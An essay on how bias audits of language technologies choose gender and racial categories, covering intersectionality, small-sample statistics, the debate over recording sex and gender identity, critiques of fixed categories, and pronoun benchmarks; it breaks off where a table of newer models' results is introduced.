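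Crenshaw asks for more than testing combinations. She argues that including Black women in an existing framework won't solve the problem if other people's experiences shaped the framework. For example, feminist writers often observed that society teaches people to see men as powerful and women as passive. Crenshaw replies that Americans don't see Black men as powerful or Black women as passive, and that Black women face a different stereotype, the domineering matriarch. A bias test based on words like "passive" could therefore include Black women and still miss the stereotype that affects them. The occupation test had the same weakness for the word "nonbinary", so a new category sometimes needs a new measure as well.

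Kong finds that in most computer science research on intersectional fairness, researchers split people into finer groups and seek equal rates across them without asking how racism and sexism produced the differences.

### The objection that any list leaves someone out

A critic can answer that no list is complete, so a study with three genders is open to the same complaint as a study with two. The number of possible groups grows fast with each added attribute. Himmelreich and colleagues combine three yes-or-no attributes with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, and get 2,592 groups before they consider age. Kong calculates that 30 yes-or-no attributes would produce more than a billion. Kearns and colleagues add that no system that makes mistakes can be fair to every conceivable group, because the people it gets wrong would count as a group.

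Dev and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that sorting gender into fixed units will inevitably marginalise some people, but "to varied extents". The standard reply to the objection is that some omissions matter more than others. Kong imagines a hiring system that has learned to mark down Asian women because the company rarely promoted them. It might also mark down Asian men who are US citizens and went to West Coast universities. The men's poor record at the company could be a coincidence, while the women's could result from discrimination. Kong argues that researchers should choose groups by looking at how society oppresses people, and that this choice is unavoidably political.

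This is a good reply to the argument that two categories are acceptable because no number is perfect. It doesn't settle where researchers should stop adding categories, though, and people disagree about which forms of oppression a study should cover. Using only the groups that the law protects would be simpler, but Kong notes that legal protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is recent, so researchers who followed this rule would have left those groups out for decades.

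Requiring statistical evidence of harm before adding a group is also a problem, because data that lack a category for the group can't provide that evidence. Kong cites the experience of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a non-binary trans person, at airport security. The officer must press "male" or "female" before the body scanner runs, and either choice can set off an alarm. Nobody can calculate the false alarm rate for non-binary passengers from the scanner's records, because the machine has no such category. Surveys and interviews can reveal such problems before any statistics exist. Asking 19 respondents may be enough to find a problem, though 19 is far too few to measure how common it is.

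## The case for keeping the categories few

A researcher can want fair treatment for non-binary people and Native Americans and still run a study with two genders and four racial groups. Most of the reasons are practical. The available data use those groups, earlier studies reported results for them, anti-discrimination law covers them, and no project has the money to test every group. The statistical reason is harder to rebut. A study that compares many small groups will usually find large gaps between them, even if the system treats everyone alike.

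### Existing data and earlier results

Some bias tests compare a system's output with official figures, which often include only two genders. The employment figures that Rudinger and colleagues used, for example, had no category to compare with *they*, so leaving the pronoun out looks sensible.

That problem affects only tests that need an outside benchmark. A researcher can test whether a system links *they* to the right person as often as it does *she* without employment figures, because the sentence itself determines the correct answer.

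Official data are also less uniform than they were. In *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, Sullivan (2025) examined questions in surveys held by the UK Data Service. Only 2 of the 68 surveys from 2010 to 2014 included a question about gender identity, compared with 47 of the 70 from 2020 onwards. Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London who led the review for the UK government, regards much of the change as a loss of data on sex. Whether or not she is right, researchers in the UK can less easily justify binary gender categories by saying that the data are binary.

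However, new questions can fail. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked people whether their gender identity matched the sex on their birth registration. In *Counting transgender people in Britain*, Biggs argues that the wording confused many respondents into declaring a trans identity by mistake. Such mistakes distort the count of a small group far more than that of a large one. Suppose 500 people in a town of 100,000 are trans, and 0.5% of the other 99,500 misread the question and declare a trans identity. The census will record about 1,000 trans people, and about half of them won't be trans. This is a good reason to test a question before using it. The problem barely affects template tests, where the researcher chooses the pronoun.

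Keeping the same categories also makes studies easier to compare. Abdu and colleagues note that scientists may choose racial categories because they are widely accepted, stay the same over time and allow comparisons across studies. If one audit finds a gap of 8 points between women and men and the next uses five gender categories, readers may struggle to tell whether the system improved.

But researchers who start with finer categories can merge them later, while a category that the data never divided can't be split. In a template test, leaving out the sentences with *they* gives exactly the scores for *he* and *she* that a two-pronoun test would have given. Survey results are harder to compare, because some people who would have ticked "woman" on a form with two boxes will tick "non-binary" on a form with three, so the new "women" aren't quite the same group as the old ones. Research on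 race has less uniformity to protect, since Abdu and colleagues found 14 category schemes in 24 papers.

### Legal categories and the largest groups

A company that tests a hiring tool may mainly want to know whether it is breaking the law, and a short list of categories that matches the law can help it find out. Abdu and colleagues found that the categories in fairness papers often resemble legal ones.

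The usual short lists don't match the law very well, though. Britain's Equality Act protects people from sex discrimination, and separately protects anyone who is changing their sex, has changed it or proposes to. Sullivan warns that a public body that mixes sex and gender identity in one question may breach its equality duty, because the answers identify neither characteristic. On that reasoning, the body needs data on both, and comparing women with men provides data on only one. Racial lists have a similar problem outside the US. Himmelreich and colleagues mention discrimination against Hungarian Roma in housing and against French people of Maghrebi descent in the labour market, neither of which would be detected by an audit that used US census groups.

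The argument for starting with the largest groups is that a small improvement for them can prevent more errors than a large improvement for a small group. The hypothetical system with 1,000 users makes errors for 10% of the 495 women and 60% of the 10 non-binary people. Cutting the women's rate to 8% would prevent about ten errors, while eliminating every error for the non-binary users would prevent six. A team that can make only one repair, and that counts every error equally, should start with the women.

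This argument assumes that the two repairs take the same effort and that researchers learn as much from another comparison of women with men as from a first study of neopronouns. The second assumption is doubtful when 138 of 151 papers on gender have only compared women with men. Counting errors also ignores how they are distributed among people. Each non-binary user in the example is six times as likely as a woman to get an error, and someone who thinks the worst-treated deserve priority will choose differently. Even a good reason to begin with large groups wouldn't justify leaving out smaller ones.

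### The argument for recording binary sex

The most developed defence of a binary category concerns sex rather than gender. In *A big ask*, Sullivan (2023) defines sex as a binary, unchanging biological category based on reproductive function. She uses "gender" to mean the stereotypes and social roles that a society attaches to each sex, and she distinguishes it from gender identity. She wants researchers to record sex by default because being male or female affects people physically and socially. She argues that nobody can monitor sexism without this information.

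Sullivan's *Why we Need Data on Both Sex and Gender Identity* gives the example, among others, of sex-selective abortion, which leads to more males than females being born in countries such as China and India, where males have higher status. The cause is social, but the selection is based on sex, and gender identity plays no part in it.

She also argues that testing whether gender identity explains differences in earnings or health better than sex does, as some people hold, requires both variables for the same people. If most people answer a single question with their sex and a few answer with their gender identity, an analyst can't separate the two effects. Two-category gender data can also leave people out. Personnel Today, reporting on Sullivan's review, describes employment data that record gender identity and exclude non-binary employees, so nobody can tell whether non-binary males and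 females fare differently at work.

Rare exceptions don't persuade her to abandon the binary. She puts births with any ambiguity about sex at less than 0.02%. She compares them to the unusual cases in which doctors can't easily tell whether someone is alive, which nobody takes as a reason to stop collecting mortality statistics. She opposes asking about such rare conditions in general surveys because the question is intrusive, might identify people, and would produce too few cases to analyse.

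Sullivan's review recommends asking "What is your sex?" with two possible answers. For organisations that also need to know who is trans, it suggests a separate question whose answers include trans woman, trans man and non-binary. A researcher who asked both questions would record more about non-binary people than most papers on bias in language technologies do, so Sullivan's argument doesn't support the typical study in that field. Her proposal also applies mainly to studies of real people. A résumé contains a name and perhaps a pronoun, and a test that varies the name measures the response to an apparent sex or gender.

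The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, accept that surveys shouldn't mix sex and gender, but make gender the default. Their report *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) recommends that the National Institutes of Health routinely collect gender, because it is often more relevant for monitoring discrimination, and collect sex only where bodily traits matter, as in some medical screening. The report treats sex as a cluster of traits, such as chromosomes, hormones and genitals. Because these traits don't always correspond and some can change, it considers a single male-or-female item inadequate. It favours asking for both sex assigned at birth and current gender identity, because comparing the answers finds more trans people than asking people directly whether they are trans.

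In practice, both sides would often ask two questions. They disagree about which question should be the default and whether "male" and "female" are the only possible answers to the one on sex. The University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026) summarises a critique by Jay Todd and Felicity Callard, who argue that a binary question leaves some intersex people, whose sex characteristics don't fit the usual pattern, without an accurate answer. They also object that the Sullivan Review allows officials and interviewers to record sex by looking at someone, which could misclassify people whether or not they are trans.

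Some critics doubt that letting people answer by gender identity distorts statistics on women and men much. Fugard (2020), in *Should trans people be postmodernist in the streets*, judged the changes proposed for the 2021 census unlikely to cause harm. The arithmetic supports this for common outcomes. If 0.5% of the people recorded as women are trans women, and their rate on some outcome differs by 20 points from that of other women, the overall figure for women moves by 0.1 points. But a few people can badly distort the figure for a rare outcome, such as a disease that one sex almost never gets, so Sullivan's case is much stronger there.

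Others reject her framework. Hines, in *Counting the Cost of Difference*, welcomes a census based on self-declared gender as recognition that people experience gender in fluid and diverse ways. Navarro (2026), in *Separating sex and gender is statistical malpractice*, opposes recording birth sex separately in most settings because doing so can reveal that someone is trans.

### How much a small group can reveal

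The statistical argument for few categories is better than the argument from custom. Fewer categories leave more people in each group, which makes each group's error rate easier to estimate. If a system makes errors for a share *p* of a group and a researcher tests *n* of its members, the measured rate will fall within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the true rate about 95% of the time. At a true error rate of 10%, this margin is about 2.6 percentage points for 495 people and 19 points for 10. The formula is crude for ten people, since an error rate can't be negative, but a group of that size with a true rate of 10% will show no errors about 35% of the time.

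A sample of ten people is still enough to detect a severe problem. In the hypothetical system, six of the ten non-binary users got errors. If their true error rate were 10%, like everyone else's, six or more errors would occur in about one in 7,000 such samples. Milder problems are harder to detect with so few people. Two errors in ten is double the normal rate, but a group with the normal rate would have two or more errors in 26% of samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%, a researcher needs about 200 people in each group. If 1% of users are non-binary, a random sample would need about 20,000 users to include 200 non-binary people.

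Combining attributes makes the groups smaller still. Four genders and seven racial groups make 28 cells. If a researcher tests 50 people in each cell and the true error rate is 10% in every cell, the measured rates will scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Under the normal approximation, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is about 5 points with two groups and about 17 points with 28. A report that the system fails some groups 17 points more often than others would be wrong, because a gap that size is expected by chance when 28 groups are compared.

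### Correcting the measured gap

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the problem affects more than the gap between best and worst. In simulations with 5,000 people in 5 to 150 equal groups, they tested six summaries of how much a system's performance varies across groups, including the ratio of best to worst and the average distance from the mean. All six exaggerated the true differences, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. A company that compares 15 age groups and 40 language groups could therefore conclude that its system is less fair across languages than across ages when the true variation is the same.

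They derived the size of the error for one summary, the variance. On average, the measured variance across groups equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, which is the random scatter in each group's measured rate. In the example with 28 cells, the true variance is zero and each cell's sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9 / 50, or 0.0018, so a researcher would expect to measure a variance of 0.0018 even though no real differences exist. Researchers can correct for this by estimating the sampling variance and subtracting it from the measured variance.

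A common way to calculate a margin of error for the corrected figure is the bootstrap, in which the researcher repeatedly draws new samples from the data already collected and recalculates the result each time. Each redraw adds random variation on top of the variation already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much. They tested this on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance, which should be about 95% of the time.

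| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The top two rows are the alarming ones. When the system treated all 100 groups alike, the uncorrected method announced a disparity every time.

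Lum and colleagues then used census records from 1994 to train a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The uncorrected method found clear differences by race and by age in how often the model identified people who earned that much. With the double correction, the data were compatible with no difference. This doesn't establish that the model was fair, because the people the data set calls American Indian and Eskimo made up 0.9% of the test records, too few to tell.

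Lum and colleagues still did not recommend using fewer groups. They warned that dropping small groups from an analysis could marginalise them further, and suggested other methods, such as random-effects models, which estimate all the groups together. Such a model can pull each group's measured rate towards the overall average, more strongly for smaller groups. If true rates typically vary by about 5 points around an average of 10%, a measured rate of 15% among 495 people becomes 14.7%, while 60% among 10 people becomes about 21%.

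That adjustment prevents many false alarms, but it relies on the small group resembling the others. A system that can't handle *they* may treat non-binary users very differently from other users, and then the model will make a severe disparity look modest. The uncorrected count should appear next to the adjusted one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a Bayesian test for very small intersectional groups, where the usual large-sample approximations are unreliable.

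Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the system works well enough for every group. The answer for a small group then depends on the burden of proof. Suppose the system must be right at least 80% of the time, and it is right for seven of the ten people tested. Under their "optimist's model", the system counts as fair until the data show otherwise, and seven out of ten isn't low enough to show that. The "pessimist's model" treats it as unfair until the data show that it is good enough, and even nine out of ten wouldn't be sufficient evidence. With 495 people and 90% accuracy, the system would pass under both models. The pessimist's model gives a company a reason to test more people from small groups, so it suits decisions where a mistake does serious harm.

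### Searching for badly treated groups

Kearns and colleagues developed a way to search a huge number of groups without checking each one. The auditor trains a second model to predict the decisions of the system being audited from people's protected attributes alone, such as race, sex and age. If the second model predicts better than always giving the same answer would, the decisions are related to those attributes, and the rule it has learned describes a group that the system treats differently, perhaps Black women under 40.

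Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can always find a group that a system treats unfairly, but ordinary machine learning methods often succeed in practice. They also built the search into training, where one algorithm adjusts the system while another searches for the group it treats worst. On a data set about crime with 18 protected attributes, this roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large number of groups and kept the system usefully accurate.

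The method seems to need surprisingly little data. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million combinations, but the number of people required grows with the number of attributes, not the number of combinations. However, this guarantee applies to the method's weighted measure, which counts a disparity in proportion to the group's size, and it doesn't make an error rate estimated from ten people any more precise.

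Weighting each disparity by the group's share of the data also creates a bad incentive. Himmelreich and colleagues imagine a system that is right for 15% of one group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted disparity is 0.7 points. If a company collects more records and the share rises to 20%, the weighted disparity is 14 points, although the system is no worse. The company can therefore get a better score by not collecting the records. These audits are useful for finding mid-sized groups that nobody thought to list, but they are a poor safeguard for very small ones.

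### When data are really scarce

These calculations treat the number of people as the constraint, but in a template test the researcher can generate as many sentences as the budget allows. Reducing the expected gap among 28 equally treated cells to 5 points takes about 585 test cases per cell, or roughly 16,400 in total. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of eight groups used more than twice that many.

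Adding a category to a test of gender bias can be easy and informative. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023) added gender-neutral sentences to a template test of software that detects hate speech. The bias on neutral sentences was closer to the bias on male sentences than on female ones, which a test with two genders couldn't have shown. The result is more about language than about people, because neutral wording doesn't state that someone is non-binary.

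Generating more sentences also has limits, because sixteen thousand sentences from ten templates still use only ten phrasings, and an odd result may come from one awkward template. Researchers need varied templates and, for race, enough names that reliably suggest each group.

Scarcity is a serious constraint in studies of real users, of annotators (the people who label texts for researchers) and of naturally occurring text. Dev and colleagues, for example, found few genuine uses of *xe* in English Wikipedia. Instead of dropping a small group, researchers can recruit its members deliberately, for instance through community organisations, and then weight their results by the group's share of the population when calculating overall averages. These volunteers may differ from other members of the group, but researchers can learn far more from 200 of them than from the two who would turn up in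 a random sample of 200.

The shortage of people explains only some of the binary studies. Hardly any of the papers that Devinney and colleagues read relied on self-reported gender, and a researcher who writes the test sentences can easily add another pronoun.

### Why singular *they* is hard to score

Adding *they* creates a problem that more test sentences won't solve. In a sentence about a paramedic and a passenger, *she* can refer to either person, but *they* can also refer to both together or to other people. The verb doesn't show whether *they* is singular or plural, because "they were" is correct for both. If a system doesn't link *they* to the paramedic, it may have failed on a singular pronoun or chosen a plural reading that some human readers would accept.

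Context often resolves the ambiguity for people. Most of the online workers who checked Rudinger and colleagues' sentences agreed with nearly all the intended answers, including those for *they*. A system that gets those sentences wrong makes an error by human standards. In a sentence with less context, such as "The manager told the cleaner that they had won a prize", no answer is clearly correct, so marking one as wrong measures very little.

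Scoring is even harder when a chatbot writes freely. Suppose it writes a story about Sam, who uses *they*, and Sam's two flatmates. A program that counts pronouns can't determine whether "They left early" refers to Sam or to all three. If it counts every *they* as correct, the score will be too high. The chatbot might also use *they* for anyone whose gender the prompt doesn't mention, in which case using it for Sam isn't evidence that the chatbot can follow a stated preference.

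Careful design reduces these problems. A researcher can write stories with only one character, state that character's pronouns in the prompt, and have people read a sample of the output. Running the same sentence with "the paramedics" shows whether the system handles *they* well only as a plural. Testing *xe*, which has no plural use, also helps, although the system may fail on it just because the word was rare in the training data. The cause of an error matters to the engineer who has to fix the system, but less to Sam, who loses credit for a project if a résumé screener attributes it to a team.

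## The case against fixed categories of any number

People who disagree about how many categories to use tend to assume that everyone has a race and a gender that a good enough list would include. Some researchers reject this assumption. They think race and gender depend on how institutions and other people treat someone, so using a longer list repeats the mistake of reification, which means treating a category that society made as a natural and fixed fact about people.

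A long list of racial categories can be as arbitrary as a short one. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that the 1890 US census had eight, one more than OMB's current minimum, and that four of them were for people with African ancestry. Under the census rules described in *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019), a woman with one Black grandparent would have been a "quadroon" in 1890, a "Negro" in 1900, a "mulatto" in 1910 and a "Negro" again in 1930. Courts were also inconsistent. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to a Japanese man because he wasn't Caucasian. A year later it refused citizenship to an Indian man because he wasn't white, even though he was Caucasian.

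### Race as a relation

Hanna and colleagues conclude from this history that race is a relation between people, which censuses, courts, police forces and employers produce and keep changing, rather than an attribute a person has, like height. They don't infer that race is unreal, since a category that people invented can still determine where someone lives and how the police treat them.

If they are right, it is strange to treat race as a fixed input. Hanna and colleagues cite work by Saperstein and Penner, who found that Americans who lost social position, for instance by going to prison, sometimes "darkened" their race in later surveys. Part of a racial gap in imprisonment could then arise because imprisonment changes people's racial labels. Benthall and Haynes mention critics who attribute this finding to measurement error, but they also cite a similar result from Hungary, where people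 of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when they were short of money.

Hanna and colleagues also object to the usual fairness formulas. One of these, demographic parity, requires a system to approve the same share of every group. If a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the gap is 20 points, and it would be the same if the two figures were swapped. The formula leaves out the fact that lenders spent decades excluding Black applicants and not White ones. Adding more groups doesn't solve this, because it only produces more gaps measured the same way.

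They would study racism instead. They take the idea from public health, where some researchers now study how discrimination, rather than race, affects illness. Naming race as the cause encourages readers to look for something wrong with people's bodies, and governments may then choose policies that don't work. For algorithms, their example is a survey of predictive policing by Richardson and colleagues. In nine of 13 jurisdictions, the software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Finding this serious fairness problem didn't require comparing the software's predictions by race. The equivalent for a résumé screener would be to examine the past hiring decisions it learned from.

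This seems right as advice about where to look first. But investigators would still need categories at that earlier stage, because it is hard to see how they could establish that policing was racially biased without comparing how officers treated people of different races.

### Benthall and Haynes's dilemma

Benthall and Haynes see a problem with both ignoring race and using racial labels. If a system ignores race, it will learn from data about an unequal society and reproduce the inequality. If it uses racial labels to correct its decisions, it reinforces the labels, which in their view are unequal by definition. They point out that US civil rights law had to rely on the same categories that segregation had used.

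Their way out starts from a theory about how racial categories survive. Society assigns people to categories, then separates them by neighbourhood, school and job. The separated groups have different opportunities and get different results, and those results make the categories look real. Benthall and Haynes want software to detect the separation directly, without any racial labels, in these steps:

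1. Describe each person by yes-or-no features related to appearance, social class and national origin.
2. Add up the features of everyone in a neighbourhood to get a profile of it.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the combination of features on which the neighbourhoods differ most.
4. Score each person on that combination and use a cut-off to divide people into groups.
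5. Give those groups to an ordinary fairness method in place of racial groups.

They propose a similar procedure for social networks, with pairs of connected people instead of neighbourhoods. The idea is attractive partly because it could find a segregated group that no census has ever listed. It would also adapt as a city changed.

The method could leave out people who face the same discrimination as those it includes. Suppose darker skin and low income go together, and this accounts for most of the difference between neighbourhoods, so that each feature gets a weight of 0.7, and the cut-off is 1. A poor person with dark skin scores 1.4 and falls in the segregated group. A rich person with dark skin scores 0.7 and doesn't, although a landlord may well turn both of them away. The cut-off also divides people into two groups, so on its main dimension the method replaces one binary with another.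 It also requires data on people's appearance, perhaps from photographs, which many people would be less willing to provide than to tick a box.

Benthall and Haynes hadn't built or tested the system, and they acknowledged that its groups might not match anything recognisable as race. Hanna and colleagues agree with them about the problem but reject their solution. They argue that groups based on housing segregation may mean little in a courtroom or a school, and that people would treat the new groups as races, much as customers of ancestry-testing companies do with genetic results. They also think that replacing race with something "race-like" avoids the problem, because race itself still affects people's lives.

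### Gender assigned from outside

For gender, the best-known version of the argument concerns automatic gender recognition, software that tries to determine a person's gender from a photograph or video of their face. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, read 58 papers on the技术. About 95% of the papers treated gender as binary, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as a matter of the body. In one, the researchers wrote "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" about a photo that their software had labelled female.

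Keyes's main objection is that the software decides people's gender without asking them, which would still be true if it had perfect data and more labels. To be trans is to have a gender that differs from the one other people assumed, so a trans person's own knowledge has to take priority over an outside judgement. Keyes calls a trans-inclusive version of such a system "a contradiction in terms". Keyes also reports that researchers had already built systems with pictures of trans people in the data, and doubts that any list of labels could cover every non-binary gender.

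The same reasoning applies to software that guesses gender from a first name or a writing style. It applies much less to a template test, which classifies no real person. The argument's force also depends on what the classification is for. A researcher studying whether recruiters discriminate needs to know what recruiters perceive, so an outside judgement is the right thing to record, even when it is wrong about the applicant. The argument also wouldn't persuade someone like Sullivan, who wants to record sex and doesn't think self-knowledge settles what a person's sex is.

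Keyes doesn't oppose gender categories as such. Researchers can ask people their gender, or look for the gender terms people use in their own profiles, including informal ones such as "enby" for a non-binary person. Researchers can often skip gender altogether. An advertiser that wants to sell dresses needs to know who is interested in dresses, and gender is a poor way to guess that.

### The direction from *he* to *she*

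A measure can be built on the assumption of two genders even when nobody has sorted any people. In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) draws on queer studies, where scholars describe a binary as a way of thinking that presents two terms as equal opposites, hides the difference in power between them, and leaves no room for anything else. Calado finds this structure in methods based on word vectors, the lists of numbers that models such as GloVe use to represent words.

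Bolukbasi and colleagues published an influential example in 2016. In its simplest form, their method subtracts the numbers that represent *he* from those that represent *she* and treats the result as the direction of gender. A word's position along that direction is its gender score. To remove bias, the method sets the score of words like "programmer" to zero. It also adjusts pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" to be equally far from a neutral word like "babysit".

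Real word vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show what happens to *they*. Let *he* be (−1, 0), *she* (1, 0), *they* (0, 2) and "doctor" (−0.4, −0.5). The gender direction runs along the first axis, so "doctor" has a gender score of −0.4, on the male side. The method corrects this by moving "doctor" to (0, −0.5).

| Distance from "doctor" to | Before correction | After correction |
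| --- | --- | --- |
| *he* | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| *she* | 1.49 | 1.12 |
| *they* | 2.53 | 2.50 |

The correction fully meets its own standard, since "doctor" is now equally far from *he* and *she*. But *they* is still more than twice as far from "doctor" as either of them, and the measure can't detect this because it uses only the first number. *They* has a gender score of zero, as "gravel" might, so the measure can't distinguish a word for people who are neither women nor men from a word that has nothing to do with gender.

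Adding a third label doesn't fix this. Three labels give three directions instead of one: from *he* to *she*, from *he* to *they*, and from *she* to *they*. In ordinary text *they* is mostly plural, so the direction from *he* to *they* would largely be the direction from one person to several, and a word like "crowd" would score as strongly non-binary. Placing non-binary people halfway between *he* and *she* puts them back at zero. Using *xe* avoids the plural, but the word is so rare that its numbers are unreliable, as Dev and colleagues found with GloVe.

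Reporting how closely a word is associated with each gender separately, instead of measuring it along a gender direction, works up to a point. Dev and colleagues did this when they compared "nurse" with "woman", "man" and "nonbinary". But this method doesn't produce a single bias score to reduce towards zero, and someone has to decide what the associations ought to be.

Calado argues that making gendered words equally distant from other words was a poor goal even for two genders. "Spinster" is an insult and "bachelor" isn't, so equal distance doesn't make them equivalent. The correction is also shallow. Calado cites Gonen and Goldberg's finding that "nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" even after losing its link to openly female words.

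The third-label problem goes beyond Calado's argument, which doesn't examine non-binary identities or recommend abandoning the binary. Calado prefers methods that play with the binary, such as adding phrases like "the pretty doctor" to the training data. Word-vector methods are also old, and a test of whether a chatbot uses someone's stated pronoun doesn't need a gender direction. But the problem extends beyond vectors, because any score that subtracts one group's result from another's has two ends and a zero. Rudinger and colleagues used such a score for their paramedic sentences.

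### Whether a test can change only someone's race or sex

Many bias tests are counterfactual, meaning they compare what a system did with what it would have done if the same person had been of another race or sex. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) doubt that such a comparison always makes sense.

They mainly criticize a type of causal diagram in which arrows run from sex to its supposed effects. Their example is Berkeley's graduate school, which in the 1970s admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within departments, because a larger share of the women had applied to departments that were hard to get into. In the standard diagram, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. To look for discrimination, an analyst holds the department fixed and changes only the sex.

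This requires what statisticians call modularity, the assumption that one arrow can be changed while everything else in the diagram stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use an example from religion to explain why it may fail. Someone might draw an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Mass" and then ask what effect being Catholic has apart from Mass, the Pope and the resurrection. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but such features are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of it. If every Catholic went to Saturday services at a synagogue instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

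They say the same of sex. Part of what being a woman means in this society is that people associate maths with men and steer girls away from it. Without all such facts, sex would be only a bodily feature, comparable to attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected everyone with attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but the rejections wouldn't be discrimination in the usual sense, because nothing else in those people's lives depends on their earlobes. So an analyst who strips away the "effects" of sex to isolate sex itself has removed what makes sex discrimination a special kind of wrong.

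Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mention name-based audits only in passing, as another place where people make the same mistake. With a language model, the experiment itself is coherent. If the researcher changes "Emily" to "Lakisha" and leaves every other word alone, any consistent change in the score must come from the name. The problem is calling this the effect of race alone. Hanna and colleagues note that Kohler-Hausmann has elsewhere made a similar distinction, denying that audits isolate an effect of race but accepting that some provide evidence for an ethical judgement.

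The objection affects how tests are designed. Vohra and Ravikiran treated the link between names and social class as a complication. If class is part of what race means in the US, a researcher who carefully picks middle-class Black names may remove some of the discrimination under study. Using identical résumés can also hide discrimination. A screener that marks down graduates of historically Black colleges will pass a test in which Emily and Lakisha went to the same state university. Adding names for five more groups reduces neither problem.

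### How people come to be in a category

Mickel asks who puts people into racial categories and by what signs, a process sociologists call racialisation. The answers vary by place. People of mixed African ancestry count as Black in the US but have their own category, "coloured", in South Africa. In Australia, "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people, whom Americans wouldn't call Black. Skin colour matters most in the US, while hair and facial features also count in much of Latin America, so two people with the same skin tone may end up in different groups there. The label "Black" in a data set can therefore mean different things in Sydney and Chicago, and a developer who moves the data set from one to the other may not notice the difference.

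Categories can vary even within one country and one profession. Mickel found some US studies that counted Filipinos as Asian and one that counted them as Hispanic. Most Americans see many Afro-Latino people as Black, but a form that treats "Latino" as a race doesn't distinguish them from Latino people seen as White.

To show that such choices matter, Mickel trained simple models on the COMPAS data to predict who would be arrested again. None of the models was given anyone's race, but each was trained on a different set of people, based on a plausible reading of a scheme such as "White and non-White". Overall accuracy barely changed. Among Hispanic defendants who did reoffend, the model trained on everyone correctly identified 42%, while the model trained with "non-White" limited to Hispanic people and those labelled "Other" identified 36%. The percentages imply that the test data had just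 45 such defendants, so the difference is three people. This result illustrates how the definition of a group could affect its members, but it is weak evidence of an actual effect.

### Why audits still need groups

The main reply to all these critics is that nobody can demonstrate a disparity without grouping people somehow. COMPAS didn't use race as an input, so ProPublica had to rely on the sheriff's unexplained race labels. Those labels were bad data by every standard in this debate, but ProPublica couldn't have shown the disparity in the scores without them.

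Refusing to use categories can also serve people who would rather not discuss inequality. A company that has deleted race from its records, for example, can truthfully say that it sees no racial gap. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (Watson-Daniels, 2024) applies the work of the sociologist Bonilla-Silva, who describes how neutral-sounding arguments make racial inequality look reasonable. One such argument is that neighbourhoods are segregated because people like to live near others like themselves, which ignores a long history of discriminatory housing policy.

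This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish categories, but few of the critics do. Hanna and colleagues say that race "cannot and should not be done away with entirely". They accept reporting separate results for each group to describe how a system behaves, as long as researchers justify the groups. Mickel wants racial categories in data sets because audits depend on them. The reply doesn't justify using the same four racial groups and two genders for every question in every country.

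A middle position is to choose the categories for each harm and each place. Hanna and colleagues, adapting a table by the sociologist Wendy Roth, go beyond the distinction between observed and self-identified race. The relevant measure for racial profiling in the street is the race that strangers assume at first sight. For discrimination at work or in housing, it is the race that people infer from an interaction, including someone's accent, language and surname. For voting, it is how people describe themselves in their own words. Most language technologies don't process faces, so the measure based on language and surname is probably the closest fit for a résumé screener or a chatbot. For gender, a test for misgendering needs the pronouns a person uses, while a test for hiring bias needs whatever a recruiter would notice.

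Mickel turns the same idea into CIRCSheets, a questionnaire for developers. Its questions include why they chose their categories, who assigned people to them, what happens to people with more than one race, and whether anyone will use the data in another country. When Mickel filled it in for the COMPAS data, many of the answers were some version of "unclear".

The middle position makes studies harder to compare, and it leaves room for researchers to choose groups that serve their own interests, which worries Abdu and colleagues. It also only partly prevents reification, since readers may mistake even a carefully chosen label for a natural kind. Self-serving choice is the easiest of these problems to reduce, because a team can write down its groups and its reasons for them before it sees any scores.

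## What tests find when they go beyond women and men

Tests with more than two genders often find failures that comparing women with men would miss, although the best models have closed some of these gaps. Much of the early work was about pronouns. Cao and Daumé built a data set for coreference resolution that includes neopronouns and, according to Weber and colleagues, represents trans and non-binary people better. In 2023, Hossain and colleagues released MISGENDERED, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) that measures whether language models use a person's stated pronouns.

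A typical MISGENDERED item gives the pronouns of someone called Aamari as *xe/xem/xyr* and asks the model to complete "___ rarely showed any emotion". The models in the original study scored an average of 75.9% for *he* and *she*, 31.0% for *they* and 7.6% for neopronouns. When the prompt included a few solved examples, the score for neopronouns rose to between 45% and 65%, so the models could often produce these pronouns when the prompt showed how the task worked.

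### Pronouns in newer models

In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to the July 2025 versions of five models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models were given no solved examples.

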